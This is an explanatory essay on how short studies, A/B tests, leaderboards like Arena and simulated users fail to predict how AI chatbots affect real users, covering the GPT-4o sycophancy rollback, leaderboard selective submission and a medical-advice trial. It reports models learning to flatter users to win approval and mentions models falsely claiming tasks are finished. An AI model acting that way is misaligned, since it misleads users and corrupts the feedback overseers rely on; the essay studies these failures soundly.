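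Short and long tests can also favor different designs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI system that agreed with them, others used a neutral or a challenging system, and a control group used none. By the end, people with the agreeable system were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. But when a separate group of 500 people briefly tried all three styles, 54.6% chose the agreeable one.

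In that experiment, users of the agreeable and neutral systems felt more understood as the weeks went by, whereas participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less so. The reason is unclear because the models, topics and survey questions all differed. Good impressions of an AI system don't always fade with time, so subtracting a standard amount for novelty would not be a reliable way to correct the results of a short study.

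### Eight tutors over one semester

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors checked an AI system's work as part of their ordinary job on a university statistics course. The system, a learning assistant, helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behavior. Over three months, the researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after weeks 6 and 12, and gave out four questionnaires. In week 9 they introduced a new interface and adjusted the assistant in response to the tutors' comments.

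Six of the eight tutors called the work repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. One no longer wanted to read the conversations. Oversight came up less and less in the weekly meetings. A one-hour study could have missed this even with many more tutors, because each would have stopped after a few conversations.

Only one of the eight tutors reported a growing sense of mastery between weeks 5 and 9. They seldom learned whether their comments had changed anything, and without such feedback people can repeat a task for months without knowing if they are doing it well. Mastery ratings rose for seven tutors after they got the new interface. The improvement may be real, but they used the interface for only about three weeks, while it was still new, and the assistant's behavior had changed at the same time.

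The study's account of the tutors' standards is perhaps its most useful part. In the first workshop, several tutors described their judgments as a matter of opinion. By the second, one had noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another, and others were asking for a shared rule. A person has to judge many conversations before meeting the same problem twice, so a short study is unlikely to reveal this kind of inconsistency. The researchers argue that a better interface can't fix the inconsistency, because someone first has to decide how the assistant should behave.

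The way tutors answered the questionnaires may also have drifted. A new feature let tutors share interesting conversations, and they said it created a sense of community. Yet all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. The researchers suspect the feature had made tutors aware of how little contact the work involved. If so, the ratings fell because tutors had come to expect more, and comparing averages before and after would wrongly suggest the feature had failed.

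Eight tutors are enough to reveal common problems like these. But they all worked on the same course and talked in groups, where one person's complaint can prompt another's, so their eight mentions of repetitiveness are not independent. More importantly, the study didn't measure whether the tutors caught fewer of the assistant's mistakes as they lost interest.

### Labels and oversight judgments

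There is very little direct evidence on how preference labels change over weeks of work. In their paper on real human feedback, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this setting. They rely on survey research, which has found that people answer very differently late in a long questionnaire. The ratings collected by Kirk and colleagues come closest to preference labels, but each participant scored a single model, whereas most labelers compare two answers side by side. Novelty might matter less when labelers compare answers from two equally familiar models.

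In preference learning, the questions also change along with the labeler. Early clips of a robot show aimless movement, while later ones show competent attempts that differ only slightly. If labels get worse toward the end, the labeler may be tired or the choices may be harder. The crowd that taught simulated robots to stand and walk seemed to give its least useful labels in the last rounds, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

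The evidence on oversight is mostly about how people feel. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked messages drafted by an AI tutor and edited or rewrote about a quarter of them. Over the trial, their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, with an estimated 90% probability that the increase was real. The increase could reflect well-earned trust or declining vigilance, which would call for different responses. It is plausible that overseers will become careless after months of routine work, but that claim, like the more hopeful one that they will learn a system's weaknesses, rests on analogy with other kinds of monitoring.

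The people who judged debates between language models spent four weeks on their final test. If the records include dates, researchers could compare their accuracy from week to week.

### Telling the changes apart

The simplest remedy is a run-in period, in which people use a system before the researchers start measuring. It needs to be long enough for results to settle. The gap between warm and cold chatbots was still narrowing after four weeks, and a run-in for the home robots could have ended when opinion was lowest. Researchers should also keep the early data, since a tool that people abandon in the first week has failed even if those who keep using it like it.

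Researchers can tell whether the person or the material has changed by mixing answers of known quality into each week's work. They use new versions of equal difficulty each time so that people can't rely on memory. They need to count both the errors people catch and the sound answers they wrongly flag.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 70% | 20% |
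| Week 4, more skilled | 80% | 12% |
| Week 4, tired | 60% | 30% |
| Week 4, more lenient | 57% | 12% |

The lenient reviewer can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence before flagging one. If one answer in ten is wrong, this reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 79% to 85%, because most answers are correct and fewer of them are wrongly flagged. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement even though the reviewer now misses more errors.

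Staggering when people start using an AI system helps researchers separate the effects of experience from those of other changes over the same period. Researchers might randomly assign people to begin in week 1, 3 or 5, then give everyone the same answers to review in week 5. The groups would differ in experience but share the same season, workload and version of the system. If only half of the eight tutors had received the new interface in week 9, the other half would have shown how much of the change came from the approaching end of the semester, provided the two halves didn't discuss the study with each other.

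*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* used several of these ideas with only five people. The researchers first installed the robot in homes at different times between October 2020 and January 2021 for an exploratory phase of two to five months, removed it in March 2021, and returned it in May for 18 months. A replacement robot confused one participant because its count of days since activation had reset to zero. The staggered first installations can't support a statistical comparison with so few people, but they make it easier to see whether an early change was tied to the robot's arrival or to the calendar date.

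Studying people over weeks of use can be inexpensive if each session is short. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour. At that rate, twenty conversations of five to ten minutes would cost £20 to £40 a person, before surveys and bonuses, so following 200 people for a month would cost at most £8,000 on the same basis.

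## From test panels to millions of users

A month-long trial is closer to ordinary use than a one-hour test, but the result of either carries over to a product such as ChatGPT only if four assumptions hold. Such a product has hundreds of millions of users, who ask their own questions, come back day after day, and give feedback that changes the model.

| Link | Assumption | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
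| Participants to users | Users will respond as the participants did | People who volunteer to try new software forgive mistakes that others won't |
| Test tasks to real requests | A system that does well on test questions will do well on people's own | A patient leaves out a symptom that an exam question would include |
| One session to habitual use | First reactions will last | Praise that pleases someone on Monday annoys them by Friday |
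| Fixed model to retrained model | Approval will still indicate quality after the model trains on it | The model learns to win approval without giving better answers |

Recruiting more people, or more varied people, helps only with the first link. The last link has no counterpart in a drug trial, because patients' opinions don't change the pill. Suppose 60% of people approve of an accurate answer, 50% approve of an inaccurate one, and flattery adds 15 points to either. While the model seldom flatters anyone, approval is a fair guide to accuracy. But training that rewards approval also rewards flattery, and an inaccurate answer with flattery gets 65% approval, more than the 60% for an accurate answer without it. Approval then stops being a sign of accuracy, even though people's tastes haven't changed.

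### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Other changes affected the model's memory and how up to date its information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

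Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people using different versions of a product. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

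| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | It begins a full return to the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and a handful reached the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers' warning was more specific than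 OpenAI's account suggests.

### What the larger sample measured

The A/B test may have measured users' approval accurately. The complaints after the launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are not a random sample either, and perhaps most people enjoyed the update, as the test had indicated. The mistake was to treat approval as a sign that the update was good for people, and a larger test would not have corrected this.

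In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is probably true, but measuring approval for longer might not have been enough. Next-day return is a less immediate measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favored HH. People come back to a chatbot because it is useful, because it flatters them, or because they have become dependent on it, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish these reasons.

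The test was also partly circular. Thumbs-up ratings helped both to train the model and to evaluate it, much as Scale AI's labelers had both trained and evaluated the 2019 summarizer that learned to copy. Choosing the most popular of several versions made this worse, because the version that flattered people most had a good chance of being chosen.

Large samples are still necessary for detecting rare harms. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random panel of 20 people would have about a 1.4% chance of including even one. If an update doubled the rate, an A/B test would need about 34,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The company would also have to be looking for it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations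 for signs of psychological distress.

### The testers were not proof either

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. He had the benefit of hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how often its testers have misgivings about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have misgivings about 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would have misgivings about 8 bad ones and 36 good ones, so only 18% of their misgivings would be justified.

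A company that withheld every update its testers disliked would then usually be wrong. But a vague warning can still justify a closer look, and a test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI went back to a version it had released in late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI says its expert testers try each new model before launch, so they had presumably tried that version too, and OpenAI still released it.

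OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to expert testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Using volunteers again raises the problem of who takes part, because people who sign up to test a chatbot probably use it more than most. The company also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

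### How a public leaderboard turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone who visits its website vote between two anonymous models. Unlike the labelers who trained InstructGPT, these voters wrote the request themselves and know what they wanted. As Liu and colleagues point out, such leaderboards rest on the same kind of paired comparison as reward models. On the usual scale, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

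$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their contests. This prediction can fail when different qualities decide different contests, for example if A beats B on accuracy and B beats C on friendliness.

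The voters are self-selected. The site's operators, who later called themselves LMArena, reported that it collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or just under three per address. By mid-2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so the ratings reflect the people who choose to vote and the questions they ask. With so many votes, sampling error in the overall ranking can be tiny, but the ranking could still be wrong for a hospital or a school.

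A vote also records only a first reaction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. VentureBeat described a website where people could compare answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Someone could pick GPT-5 in every round and still miss the old model, because an attachment formed over months doesn't depend on which model gives the better answer in a single comparison.

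### Style and selective submission

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024) showed that rankings changed with controls for answer length and formatting such as headings and lists. This kind of analysis attributes part of a win to the answer's style and treats the rest as a measure of the model. Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the controls to emojis and positive tone. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

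These corrections can remove real differences in quality. One answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other left out, and controlling for length would then wrongly lower the model's score. Arena makes a similar point about tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

Developers can influence rankings too, by choosing which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish the one with the highest score, and that score will tend to be too high because it partly reflects luck. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

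Arena correctly replied that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped. A gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in four. But Singh and colleagues' argument depends on such chance differences, because a developer allowed to enter twice can keep the higher score. With that margin of error, the higher-scoring of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points too high.

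| Lead | Share of votes it implies | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 51.6% | Arena's estimate of the gain from 50 private tests, after 3,000 votes |
| 17 points | 52.4% | Gap between the two identical entries |
| 38 points | 55.4% | Gap between two real variants of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered |
| 100 points | 64.0% | Singh and colleagues' simulated gain from 10 private tests |

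The 100-point figure is the weakest. Arena objected that it depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and elsewhere the same paper gives a gain of only about 50 points from 20 tests. The 100-point gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the 50-point gain would require about 27. Even a gain of 11 points would be enough to overtake a close rival.

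Arena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. An advantage due to luck does disappear, but a version that really suits the site's visitors keeps its advantage because the new votes come from the same kind of people. Arena considers this a benefit because private testing helps developers find their best models. It welcomed testing that helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", though GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings also reflected the preferences of a great many people.

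Training on the site's data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain in real votes.

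Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's business depends on its reputation. Singh and colleagues say only some developers knew they could test many versions, while Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Willison complained that Arena ignored the problem of choosing the best of many private scores in its short reply on social media, though Arena did estimate the size of the problem in its longer reply.

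Sometimes the ranked model is not the one people get. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick ranked second, and users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 404 Media report, the reason may have been that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

### Arena in 2026

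Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address some of these problems. If a developer releases a model that it has tested privately, the score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that shows a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one shown, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests. A model needs at least 1,000 votes for a rating and usually gets more. With exactly 1,000, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way.

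Besides ranking models, Arena now has a service called Max that uses more than 5 million votes to choose which model should answer each request. If voters favor confident or well-formatted answers, people who never voted may get more such answers.

According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, so it earns money from some of the organizations it ranks. It has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several top places in the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. The behaviors in this ranking matter more for safety than whether an answer is pleasant to read, but they are harder for users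 to judge. For example, a user who believes a false report that a task is finished has no reason to mark the model down.

### Medical advice with and without real users

Arena's visitors say which answer they prefer, but not whether it helped them make a better decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name any conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

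Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Finally, they repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and asked the model being tested for help.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
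|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models with real users | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without an assigned model | About 47% | About 43% |

Bean and colleagues found that models on their own named relevant conditions far more often than people using them did. People using a model also named relevant conditions less often than people without one, and were no better at deciding what to do. About a dozen answers would have been enough to show the gap between users and the models alone. Showing that users also did worse than people without a model takes about 190 answers per group, and the study had 600.

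The transcripts show where information was lost. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. About half of the models' correct suggestions did not appear in the person's final answer. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were right, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

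Small differences in what people wrote could greatly change the advice they received. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated users reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing what to do. They were also far too uniform. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never. Repeating a run adds little information when the result is always the same, so the 300 simulated conversations provided not much more than 30 would have.

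The simulated users were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in the simulated score for choosing what to do corresponded to an increase of only about 3 points among real users. For naming conditions, no model's simulated scores had a detectable relationship with real users' scores. Each comparison used only ten scenarios, so a weak relationship could still exist, but a close match is very unlikely.

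Other researchers have reported better results for simulated patients, perhaps because they compared them with different people. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), three physicians played the patients, and GPT-4o behaved most like them. But physicians know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues' participants often didn't. The paper also found similar results when a second model played the patients, but that doesn't show that either model resembles the public. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports as an advantage that its simulator was more consistent than human participants. That consistency makes comparisons between models less noisy, but it removes the variation that led to two people with the same headache getting opposite advice.

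Bean and colleagues' study still differs from real use. Participants received £2.25 to imagine someone else's symptoms. A person in pain can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. Current models also far surpass the three tested in the study, which ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether real users would benefit. Better models could solve part of the problem by asking for missing details, but only a new study with people can show how much.

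### Few studies have a matching deployment

To check whether a study predicted what happened after release, researchers need results for the same system and the same outcome from before and after. Such published pairs are very rare. Of the three cases here, only the GPT-4o update comes close, but OpenAI's accounts omit the number of testers, the number of people in the A/B test, how strongly they preferred the update, and the number of complaints. Arena collects votes before and after a model's release, but both sets come from its own visitors. Bean and colleagues' experiment has no corresponding deployment.

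Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study which found that models of human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. That result predicted the direction of the GPT-4o failure two years in advance, though not its timing or severity. The study measured a general tendency in what people reward, which a laboratory study can detect without otherwise resembling a product.

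Another example is the more humanlike voice that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. They were right that people could become attached to it, and their reaction was one reason OpenAI studied the subject. Their experience also suggested that the voice was the cause, but the month-long trial that followed, by Fang and colleagues, found that the voice made no difference.

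The public record is also biased toward failures, because users never see the bad updates that a few testers stop, and nobody investigates the good ones they approve. The GPT-4o episode became public because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often A/B tests or expert testers are right.

Companies could fix this by publishing what their tests predicted for each release and what happened afterwards. It would take a while to learn much. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. Even if a test had been right about all five, its true success rate could still be as low as 48%.
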